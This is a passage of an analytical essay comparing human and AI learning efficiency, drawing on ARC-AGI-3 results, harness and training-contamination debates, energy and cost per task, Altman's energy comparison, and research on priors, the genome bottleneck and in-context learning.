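Software written specifically for the test is a bigger problem. In an early experiment, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses while looking at three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness apparently contained a strategy that suited only some games.

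By the end of July, several teams had reached 99% or more on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. In Zeng and colleagues' harness, for example, the model writes a game's rules as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. They reached 99% by running one model first, replaying games that scored below 80 with a second model and keeping the better result for each game. Human testers had only one attempt. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

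Chollet distinguished between these cases when he responded to OpenAI's July result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged that this could create "a potential parity issue" between companies, but considered it acceptable if they report the settings and the cost. Astra's 99.9% score meets that standard.

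### Preparation for this type of game

A model that had practised on thousands of similar games would look like a fast learner on ARC-AGI-3, because the test counts only the actions in the new game. A developer could produce this practice cheaply by asking a model to invent games, having it solve them, checking the solutions automatically and training on the successful attempts. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened, intentionally or not, with its first two tests. While solving one of the older puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the colour that ARC assigns to each number, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

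The private games differ from the public ones, so practising on the public games or close copies of them should help less than it did before. ARC Prize also tries to keep models prepared for the test off its official leaderboard. But it can't inspect a commercial model's training data, so it can't rule out that a company trained on many games of the same general kind.

Chollet had predicted that a model would master the test in about a year, depending on how much developers targeted it, and one did so in a little over five months. The speed is consistent with targeted training, but also with general progress and better harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game when it scored 7.8%, so the low scores may have understated what models could do. By November, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all passed 97%. The public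 evidence doesn't show whether all three companies prepared for games like these or a general ability was enough.

Preparation would also change what the result means. Astra would still have needed few actions in games it had never seen, just as a person who has played many video games might. But the practice would count as part of the training gap, and we would learn less from the result about how Astra would cope with a task unlike anything in its training.

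### Thinking that doesn't count

The rules limit a model's actions but not how much it thinks between them. A model can compare hundreds of possible plans before making a move without lowering its score. People can also stop and think, but ARC Prize asked them to finish a game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

The problem of imagined practice arises here too, most obviously when a model can run code. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it wrote programs that simulated each game and searched for a route to the goal. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added combat rules and patrol movements. An agent like this can try thousands of moves in its own simulation and make only the best ones in the game. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize says the PRO-LONG results shouldn't be compared directly with the human testers'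 results.

Astra scored 99.9% without code of this kind, but it still did a lot of work between moves. It kept notes in a compact notation of its own, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its plans. With reasoning switched off, its score with the Provider Adapter fell only from 99.9% to 96.7%, but that run cost about a quarter more, so the model probably didn't do less computing overall.

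Astra needed less new experience than the typical successful tester, but that doesn't show that it learns as efficiently as a person in every respect. Byrnes would presumably want to count its simulated moves too.

### What a perfect score leaves open

Some criticisms concern ARC as a whole. In *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, a March 2026 interview with the Santa Fe Institute computer scientist, Riley (2026) describes ARC as a test they both used to like and now have mixed feelings about. Mitchell argues that coping with novelty requires something like a world model, and doubts that language models have one. She also thinks that people owe their general abilities more to living among others than to their individual intelligence. Testing people alone on puzzles would miss much of that.

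Astra's results count against the first doubt, at least for small artificial worlds. Its notes contained explicit rules for how each game worked, and it used them to plan successful moves. The results don't address the second doubt, because ARC-AGI-3 includes no people to learn from or cooperate with.

The history of ARC is a reason for caution in interpreting both low and high scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., February 2026) found that every kind of AI system did much worse on each new version of ARC, and took this as evidence of a fundamental limitation. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored above 95% on all three versions, so the limitation was evidently not permanent. But if scores drop sharply whenever the format changes and recover within months, part of each recovery could come from systems getting used to the format.

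ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalisation but says it is not claiming that the model is a human-level general intelligence. The foundation points out that the games have fixed rules, a definite goal and a small set of moves, unlike most situations outside a test. It defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra matched people on the foundation's measure of efficiency, but 55 puzzle games are a narrow sample of what people can learn. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 and to focus it on inventing new ideas. Counting actions may no longer be a useful way to compare people and machines on that kind of task.

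## Counting energy and money per task

ARC-AGI-3 counts a model's moves but not the computing it does between them. Counting energy would include both, because brains and computers use energy whenever they practise, read or think. It would also allow comparisons across skills, unlike counting words, which doesn't suit driving, or hours, which doesn't suit puzzles. Money has similar advantages. When ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, it began to publish a cost per task next to every score. It chose cost as the measure that is "the most directly comparable between human and AI performance".

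Chollet left energy out of his formula, but he noted that information efficiency is often a proxy for energy efficiency. A learner that needs fewer examples usually has less to process. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as a physical efficiency, namely how much goal-directed work a system gets out of the information it irreversibly processes. If energy and data efficiency do go together, measuring joules could substitute for counting relevant experience, which nobody knows how to do.

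### Training energy and task energy

Training energy is the energy it takes to produce a skilled learner, and task energy is what the learner then uses for one task. People sometimes compare the energy needed to train a model with the power of a brain. But energy comes in joules and power in watts, or joules per second, so the comparison means nothing until someone chooses a length of time. Because a trained learner can do many tasks, one can also share out the training energy:

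total energy per task = task energy + training energy ÷ number of tasks done

For a person, task energy is easy to estimate. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and *ARC-AGI-3* puts the time people take to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle at about 300 seconds:

20 watts × 300 seconds = 6,000 joules ≈ 1.7 watt-hours

The whole body uses about 100 watts, so counting all of it gives 30,000 joules, or 8.3 watt-hours. That seems fair if the computer's figure includes cooling. But a person's brain uses nearly as much energy while daydreaming, so the extra energy for the puzzle is much less than 1.7 watt-hours.

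Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that a ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* independently estimates 0.3 watt-hours for a typical GPT-4o query, a tenth of an older, widely repeated figure. A brain uses that much in about a minute. If one query replaces five minutes of human thought, the model uses about a fifth of the energy the brain would have used.

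Both figures are for ordinary queries to models older than GPT-5, and a model that reasons at length uses far more energy. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports token counts for OpenAI's o3 that allow a rough estimate. On 100 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, o3 used 33.5 million tokens with six attempts per puzzle and 5.7 billion with 1,024, or about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both cases. The table assumes that a typical chat answer is 500 tokens and that o3 used as much energy per token as GPT-4o.

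| Computation | Watt-hours | Time a 20-watt brain could run |
|---|---|---|
| Typical chat query | 0.3 | 1 minute |
| One o3 attempt at a puzzle | 34 | 1.7 hours |
| Six attempts | 200 | 10 hours |
| 1,024 attempts | 34,000 | 71 days |

People solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in about 30 seconds, which takes 600 joules of brain energy. By this estimate, o3 with six attempts used 3.1 orders of magnitude more energy than a brain, and o3 with 1,024 attempts used 5.3 orders more. The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of three, but that would move each gap by only half an order of magnitude.

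Vahdati and colleagues put the energy gap on ARC at six to seven orders of magnitude. They assume a person uses 2,400 joules in two minutes, and describe AI as "megawatt-scale". Their figure is too high for the newer systems they discuss. GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, cost $11.64 per puzzle. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would buy 116 kilowatt-hours, which is 5.2 orders of magnitude more than 2,400 joules. A gap of six to seven orders would require $67 to $670 of electricity per puzzle, so OpenAI would have had to sell the service at a large loss. Even a megawatt for two minutes is only 4.7 orders of magnitude more than the person's 2,400 joules, and a data centre of that size serves many users at once.

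### What the ARC runs cost

Estimates of what o3's 2024 runs cost have changed, even though the tokens and answers are the same. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimated $200 per puzzle for the smaller run and $20,000 for the larger one, which is the source of Chollet's figure of more than $20,000. ARC Prize later recalculated both at the price of a related model, $80 per million tokens, and now lists $26 and $4,560.

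This table compares o3 with later models on ARC-AGI-1, using costs from ARC Prize and from Vahdati and colleagues' survey.

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3, six attempts | 75.7% | $26 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | $7.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.7% | $0.17 |

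The survey reports that the cost per task fell 390-fold in a year, from about $4,500 for o3 to $11.64 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Using the original estimate of $20,000 for o3, the drop would be about 1,700-fold.

Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the fall to fewer parallel attempts rather than more efficient reasoning, but this explanation is incomplete. OpenAI could have cut o3's cost by running fewer attempts, but with six, o3 scored only 75.7%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 15 points higher for less than half the price of that run. Getting a better answer from less searching is an efficiency gain, though some of it may come from training on similar puzzles. OpenAI had trained o3 itself on 75% of ARC's public training set.

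ARC-AGI-3 is much more expensive to run, because a model may have to think before each of hundreds of moves. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on GPT-6 Astra's best run with the Standard harness and $18,817 on its best run with the Provider Adapter. Each run covered 55 games, so the averages were about $475 and $342 per game.

Astra's runs also give some support to the idea that efficient learning saves energy. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting, which cost $26,098, and 38.6% at its medium setting, which cost $48,090. Astra solved games in fewer actions at the highest setting, so ARC Prize paid for fewer calls to the model.

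### What a person costs

Vahdati and colleagues write that even the most efficient leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort. They value a person's work at $0.30 to $0.60 per puzzle, based on one to two minutes at median wages. The claim evidently comes from dividing GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 per puzzle by these amounts, which gives 19 to 39. But the survey also lists Opus 4.6 at $1.88, only three to six times the human cost, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview at $0.17, less than the human cost. Flash also scored 84.7%, above the average human scores of 64% and 77% in two studies of ARC-AGI-1, though they didn't use the same puzzles.

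ARC Prize's own estimates of the human cost are far higher. In 2024 it said that a person would solve a puzzle for roughly $5, using "mere cents in energy". For ARC-AGI-2 it reported $17 per puzzle. Participants received $115 to $150 for showing up and $5 for each puzzle they solved. ARC Prize set the attendance fee partly to get enough people to come, since only 70% of those who registered did. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says participants spent an average of about 2.3 minutes per puzzle, which at $17 each is more than $440 an hour. ARC Prize believes the true minimum is $2 to $5 per puzzle, but published $17 because that was what it had paid.

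Whether the machine or the person is cheaper can depend on which of these figures is used. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $13.62 per puzzle, while the average test-taker scored 60%.

| Human cost per puzzle | Basis | Deep Think's cost ÷ human cost |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | ARC Prize's actual payments | 0.8 |
| $2 to $5 | ARC Prize's estimate of the minimum | 2.7 to 6.8 |
| $0.30 to $0.60 | One to two minutes at median wages | 23 to 45 |

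If an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes a person five minutes, the last row overstates the machine's relative cost. At the same wage of $18 an hour, five minutes of work costs $1.50, and the ratio falls to 9.

For ARC-AGI-3, the 486 participants made about six attempts each, and 58% of attempts at the public games ended unfinished. At those rates, ARC Prize paid $50 to $60 in session fees per completed game. Astra's $342 is about six times as much. If people earned only $18 an hour for the median 7.4 minutes per attempt, a completed game would cost about $5, and Astra would be roughly 65 times as expensive. The private games that Astra played are harder, so people would probably need more attempts per completed game, which would narrow both gaps.

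### Why neither unit measures learning

Prices can change for reasons unrelated to what a model learned. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3 and found that the same weighted count of tokens would cost $15 with GPT-5.4 and $30 with GPT-5.5. In preliminary tests, the actual bill was also about five times the projection because OpenAI's servers reused less of the earlier input than expected.

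Technical faults can have a similar effect. The system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) cost $38.99 per puzzle on the semi-private set and $19.69 on the public one. The paper attributes the difference mostly to failed model calls. Even in the cheaper run, 84% of calls to GPT-5.2 failed.

Measuring energy avoids the problem of prices, but the result depends on hardware. As *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) points out, the same algorithm needs more energy to reach the same performance on a less efficient machine. If DeepSeek repeated its training run on chips that used half as much electricity, the energy gap would shrink by 0.3 orders of magnitude, but the model would still need 33 trillion tokens.

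A learner can therefore use little energy but a lot of data. Suppose a person learns to recognise a bird from 10 photographs, studying each for a minute, and a small network needs a million photographs at 0.012 joules each. Both use 12,000 joules, but the network uses 100,000 times as many photographs. EfficientZero V2 does the opposite, learning from only two hours of Atari play but using a lot of computing on imagined moves. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, treats data efficiency and energy efficiency as separate goals for AI research.

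The same confusion came up in a 2019 exchange between the roboticist Rodney Brooks and a reader. Brooks's *A Better Lesson* had contrasted the 20 watts a human brain uses with the roughly 2,500 watts a self-driving car's computers needed. The reader replied that people take 10,000 hours to master a skill and machines take hours or days, so the totals might be about equal. They can be, since a brain uses 200 kilowatt-hours in 10,000 hours and a 2,500-watt computer uses the same amount in 80. But Brooks answered that 10,000 hours is the time it takes to become an expert. Equal energy would also not remove the other difference he pointed out, that children learn many concepts in seconds while some deep learning systems need millions of examples to learn them.

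Cost per task also excludes training costs, so practice on similar puzzles can lower the measured cost, just as practice on similar games can lower the action count in ARC-AGI-3.

### Are brains more efficient than computers?

Some people argue that brains are not much more efficient than computers if the energy is counted properly. On a common but very uncertain estimate, a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 5 × 10¹⁴ per joule. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, can do up to 2.5 × 10¹² per joule, so the brain is 200 times as efficient. Counting the whole body's energy use reduces this to 40 times. They then add the energy lost in turning sunlight into food, which they put at 100 to 1,000 times the loss in generating electricity from sunlight, and conclude that the computer is more efficient.

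The last step is the weakest. If the brain's energy count includes farming, the computer's should include making the chips, cooling them and building the power stations. The energy losses in growing wheat also have no bearing on how well a brain learns. And the result depends on an estimate of the brain's operations that could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

*Brain Efficiency*, an essay that works from physical limits instead, finds that the brain's wiring uses at most about ten times the minimum energy for the signals it carries. It estimates that a 2021 graphics chip used about 100 watts when the theoretical minimum was 1 watt. This is good evidence that the brain is efficient hardware, but it doesn't show that the brain learns efficiently.

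A large gap in energy may also be a small one in money. A computer that needed 10,000 times as much power as a brain would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Leaving aside the price of the computer, that is close to the $18 wage in the ARC comparison.

### Altman on the energy to train a human

In February 2026, an interviewer in New Delhi asked Altman about the electricity that AI uses. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," Altman replied, citing 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy that an AI and a person each use to answer a question once trained, and that AI had probably already caught up by this measure.

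Altman is plausibly right about the energy used by short queries, since 0.34 watt-hours would run the brain for one minute or the whole body for 12 seconds. The estimate for o3 suggests that he was wrong about long reasoning, at least for the models of 2024.

A human body that uses 100 watts consumes 17.5 megawatt-hours over 20 years. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 50 gigawatt-hours, according to *Sam Altman Wants $7 Trillion*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. That is 2,900 times as much, or 3.5 orders of magnitude. Counting only the brain's 20 watts raises the gap to 4.2 orders of magnitude.

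But OpenAI can run many copies of GPT-4 after training it once, so the table divides up the training energy. This assumes that one 0.3-watt-hour query completes a task that takes a person five minutes, and that the person does 100 such tasks a day, 220 days a year, for 40 years.

| Learner | Tasks done | Training energy per task (watt-hours) | Task energy (watt-hours) | Total (watt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
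| GPT-4, little used | 1 billion | 50 | 0.3 | 50 |
| GPT-4, widely used | 100 billion | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Person | 880,000 | 20 | 8.3 | 28 |

Counting training, the model uses less energy per task than the person after about 1.8 billion tasks. With 100 million users who each ask one question a day, that takes 18 days. But this reflects the model's popularity more than how it learns, because GPT-4 needed the same training whether it went on to answer one question or a trillion. If each task required a 34-watt-hour reasoning run, the model would never use less energy per task than the person, however many tasks it did.

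Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised Altman's comparison, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026). One obvious objection is that food isn't energy spent on training in the way a data centre's electricity is. It keeps a child alive, and parents would feed their children even if a machine did all the work. For someone worried about electricity use, a model's consumption therefore adds to the energy people use instead of replacing it.

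Altman also wanted to count the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. If they lived for 30 years on average and used 100 watts each, their energy comes to about 330 megawatt-hours for each of today's 8 billion people. GPT-4's training still used 140 times as much energy as this plus the 17.5 megawatt-hours of a person's own upbringing. And if we count our ancestors' energy for a person, we should also count it for the model, since people wrote most of the text it learned from.

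## What humans bring to a task before they learn it

Altman wanted to count the lives of our ancestors because nobody starts from nothing. A common objection to data efficiency figures makes the same point about learning:

1. How quickly a learner picks up a task depends heavily on its priors.
2. People have useful priors for most tasks, from evolution and from earlier life.
3. The machine in the comparison often starts with random parameters.
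4. The ratio of their experience therefore mostly reflects priors, and says little about which of them is better at learning.

Learning depends on priors. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador illustrates this in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Someone who assumes that the numbers lie on a straight line needs only two of them to predict that 10 comes next. Without that assumption, a curve with five adjustable parameters can fit all four numbers perfectly and still predict 42.

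Most programs that learn Atari games start from nothing, but the language models that play ARC-AGI-3 have already been trained on trillions of tokens. It is harder to tell how much of the gap priors explain when the machine does start from nothing. Researchers have tried to find out by taking priors away from people and by giving them to machines.

### Hiding familiar cues from people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding enemies and spikes. They made several versions that looked different but had the same layout and goal. For each version, they recruited 120 people online, who knew only that they should finish quickly using the arrow keys.

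| What the researchers changed | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background hides which surfaces one can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (enemies look like coins, for example) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background hides surfaces, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
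| Objects look like plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door both looked like plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did so. With every visual cue hidden, people moved around almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

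Hiding the cues made people 11 times slower, a difference of about one order of magnitude. The learning programs of the time couldn't solve this game, so it can't provide a ratio of human to machine performance. The researchers also tested a smaller game, which people finished with about 3,000 key presses when it looked normal and 6,500 when it had unfamiliar textures. A program rewarded for finding surprising situations needed about 4 million actions for either version. The gap was 3.1 orders of magnitude with the normal textures and 2.8 with the unfamiliar ones. If hiding every cue slowed people 11-fold in the smaller game too, the gap would still be 2.1 orders of magnitude.

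On these figures, visual priors explain about a third of the gap. Prior knowledge as a whole could explain more, because even the players who took 20 minutes knew that things fall down, that the left arrow key moves the character left and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they found extremely hard themselves despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. Some of the remaining gap may also no longer exist, because a better program than the one from 2018 might need far fewer than 4 million actions.

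The program also started with a prior. It took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because it used a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors to every part of the picture. Even with random parameters, a network contains any assumptions its designers built into its structure.

The experiment doesn't show whether people's priors come from evolution or from earlier life, but research on infants gives some clues. By two months, babies expect objects to move as connected wholes, and by three to five months they group things that look alike. They don't become good at recognising particular objects, or at telling a step from a cliff, until around 18 months or later. Players' performance also suffered most when they lost the cues that infants begin to use earliest.

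Priors can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space around her, and a program moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Giving a machine human assumptions

If priors explain why people learn quickly, a machine with similar priors should learn about as quickly. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021), Tsividis, Loula and colleagues tested this with a program called EMPA. It assumes that a game consists of types of objects, that each type moves in a characteristic way, that things happen when objects touch, and that the game ends when some type of object runs out.

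EMPA searches for the set of rules that best explains what it has seen, using Bayes' rule:

probability of the rules, given what happened ∝ probability of what happened, given the rules × prior probability of the rules

The agent starts by treating every set of rules it can express as equally likely. To learn more, it brings together types of objects it hasn't yet seen touch. It then uses the most probable rules to simulate the game and plan how to win.

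For a game with ten types of objects, EMPA can express more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ sets of rules. If each observation ruled out half of the remaining sets, about 125 observations would be enough to find the right one, because the base-2 logarithm of 3.6 × 10³⁷ is about 125. Restricting the search to rules of this kind makes it possible to learn a game in a few hundred moves.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each game. Everyone saw only coloured blocks, so nobody could recognise a key or a door. The researchers scored efficiency like this:

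efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

EMPA was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the 90 games and did better than people on about two thirds of them. A standard deep reinforcement learning program that started with random parameters was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. The deep learning program needed 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won the rest.

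These ratios somewhat overstate the gap in experience, because the number of levels won enters the score twice. A learner that wins half as many levels in the same number of steps gets a quarter of the score. The ratios are still good evidence that the right assumptions can improve data efficiency by several orders of magnitude in practice.

EMPA's result is weaker evidence that people learn fast for the same reason. EMPA describes rules using part of the programming language the games were written in, so its assumptions fit these games much better than a person's general knowledge does. It also receives a list of objects and their positions, while people have to work these out from the screen. Under Chollet's formula, most of this would count as priors, and EMPA would get little credit for what it learned. EMPA's developers say it is an open question whether their approach would work as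 well in environments that match its assumptions less closely.

Knowing what kinds of rules to expect wasn't enough, either. EMPA failed many games outright when the researchers made it explore at random, and it did worse when they removed parts of its planning method. Good exploration could count as a prior or as part of the ability to learn, the same ambiguity Chollet faced with innate learning strategies.

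More general assumptions help too. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) trained a small network only on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. Their first version solved about 27% of new puzzles. They then had the network treat each grid as a picture, in which position has two dimensions and a shape stays the same when it moves or grows. This raised the score to 54.5%, and combining several networks raised it to 60.4%, about the same as the 60.2% they cite for the average person.

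This network was not trained on internet text, so pretraining on text isn't the only way to get useful priors for ARC. Hu and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 pairs of grids, and it practised on altered copies of each new puzzle's examples before answering. The visual assumptions helped the network reach human skill, but people don't need this much practice on puzzles first.

### What fits in a genome

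People who make the fairness objection often describe evolution as the brain's pretraining. Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the genome is too small for this. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters, so it can store at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a whole byte per letter.) DeepSeek's largest model would take up 1,600 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, about 2,100 times as much as the genome.

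The mismatch is larger still for the brain. Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need:

10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

Listing the brain's connections one by one would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold, so the genome must instead contain rules for growing them.

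Such rules can still produce specific skills. Colts walk within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig differently shaped burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species digs like its biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* also lists the human ability to recognise face-like shapes before birth.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues, 2024) tested how much skill can pass through a small genome. The researchers represented the genome with a small network that takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They trained the larger network on a task, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, used the small one to set up the larger network again, and repeated the process.

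A network generated from a "genome" 322 times smaller than itself recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. With a genome 1,038 times smaller, it still recognised 79%. In the video game Beam Rider, a network generated from a genome about 3,500 times smaller performed about as well as a trained one.

These results weaken Patel's argument, because a genome doesn't need a separate entry for every parameter to pass on a skill. However, 3,500-fold compression is far less than 600,000-fold, and each network in the experiment had only one task. Evolution also seems unlikely to have prepared anyone's brain for chess or Python, since both appeared very late in human history. The claim that evolution pretrained the brain the way a company pretrains a language model remains implausible.

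A small genome could still make people much faster learners. EMPA's assumptions would take up a tiny fraction of the genome's 750 megabytes, yet they seem to speed up its learning by a factor of 100 or more on most of its games. But inherited skill doesn't automatically speed up later learning. When Shuvaev and colleagues trained their compressed networks further on photographs, the networks started at a higher level but improved no faster than ordinary ones. A network that inherited skill at recognising photographs learned to read house numbers much sooner than a new one, but one that inherited skill at reading digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a new one.

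In-context learning often lets a trained model pick up an invented notation from a single example, but only because of what pretraining stored in the model's parameters. The genome has no room for an equivalent store, so people must build most of theirs within one lifetime, from far fewer words. The genome argument therefore still applies, and the training gap still needs an explanation.

### Rewards as an inheritance

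Evolution may have passed on a better way of learning rather than knowledge. Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher who runs Convergent Research, defends this idea in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Pretraining gives a language model one simple goal, predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that the brain has many goals, which apply to different areas and switch on at different ages, so that a child learns the right things in a useful order. A goal can be written as a reward in a single line of computer code, and a thousand such lines would easily fit in a genome.

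Marblestone draws on a theory by Byrnes that divides the brain into a part that learns, mainly the cortex, and an older part that steers it with innate reactions. For example, the older part may make someone flinch when something small and dark scuttles toward them. The learning part gets better at predicting the flinch, using everything else it has learned. Eventually the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to cause alarm, although a reaction to English words couldn't be innate. In the same way, a child's crude innate response to friendly faces could grow into a wish for approval from people the child respects, which would make the child keen to learn from them.

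There is some indirect evidence for this. Researchers mapping the mouse brain have found many more specialised cell types in the older regions than in the cortex, as we would expect if the genome wired the older regions in detail and left the cortex to learn. But we can't tell from the cell types how much data such wiring saves. Marblestone also calls the emphasis on rewards a personal hunch.

It is unclear whether the hunch, if right, supports the fairness objection. People bring innate rewards to a task, so a machine without them is arguably at an unfair disadvantage. But these rewards are also part of how people learn. An engineer who wants to know whether the brain's learning method is better than gradient descent on next-token prediction shouldn't correct for them, because they may be what makes it better.

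### The price of each new skill

Patel's other reply is that even if trillions of tokens of pretraining only make up for what people inherit, a pretrained model should then be able to learn a new skill from as little data as an educated person needs. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, it can't. For each skill, AI developers pay hundreds of experts to write example solutions, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Data companies advertise jobs for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers who can write realistic reports on mergers. Patel adds that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough to teach AI systems complex, open-ended physical tasks.

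This comparison is better than most because both the student and the model start with prior training. But the number of experts a company hires doesn't show how many examples its model needs. As Patel points out, a company can spread the cost of training over billions of uses. So it may be worth paying for the ten-thousandth example even if the model learned most of the skill from the first hundred. A student who can already polish a Word file doesn't have that reason to keep practising.

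Direct measurements give a smaller gap, at least for simple material. In Han and McClelland's experiment with made-up facts, the gap was only half an order of magnitude, even with fine-tuning. But memorising a short list is much easier than learning to write a merger report, so the gap for professional skills could be far larger.

In-context learning is the obvious reply to Patel, since a model doesn't need a hundred professors for everything if it can follow a new notation after one example and use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once. Yet developers still pay for expert data, even though they could already put examples and manuals into a model's input. Evidently, for some skills, material in the input isn't enough, doesn't work reliably enough, or costs too much to process every time.

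### Can a model learn a whole subject from its input?

Researchers disagree about how far in-context learning can go. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2026) argues that in-context learning counts as learning mathematically, although the model relies on its prior knowledge and the examples it gets. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning probably recombines ideas the model already has, whereas changing the parameters could create new ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) says that the field now largely treats continual learning as a matter of managing what is in the model's input.

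Byrnes thinks a model can't learn a truly new subject from its input alone. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines training a model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks in its input. He predicts that it would fail at tricky questions the books don't answer directly. Concepts in linear algebra build on one another, so a student can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. For each token it writes, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many ideas it can build on top of one another. A person would need weeks or months with the same books, but their brain would change as they studied, so a page that made no sense at first would later seem easy.

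The main counterargument is that a model can write notes. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation to read when it gets to eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could train it to write notes that are especially easy for it to use. Byrnes replies that the model still has to understand the notes from scratch for every token, just as it does the textbook.

Nobody has run this experiment. GPT-6 Astra planned its moves on ARC-AGI-3 with the help of its notes, which suggests that notes are more useful than Byrnes allows. But a puzzle game has only a few rules, and Astra's training had probably covered most of the underlying ideas, such as walls and keys. Picking up a notation from one example is easier still, because a new notation usually expresses familiar ideas. Neither result shows how a model would cope with a subject whose basic concepts are all new to it.

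### Eighteen years of life, then 30 hours of driving

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with everything a self-driving system trained on, because the teenager also has years of life experience. He proposes a comparison in which a general learning algorithm first spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Byrnes says that no known algorithm would drive as well as a person after this training. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

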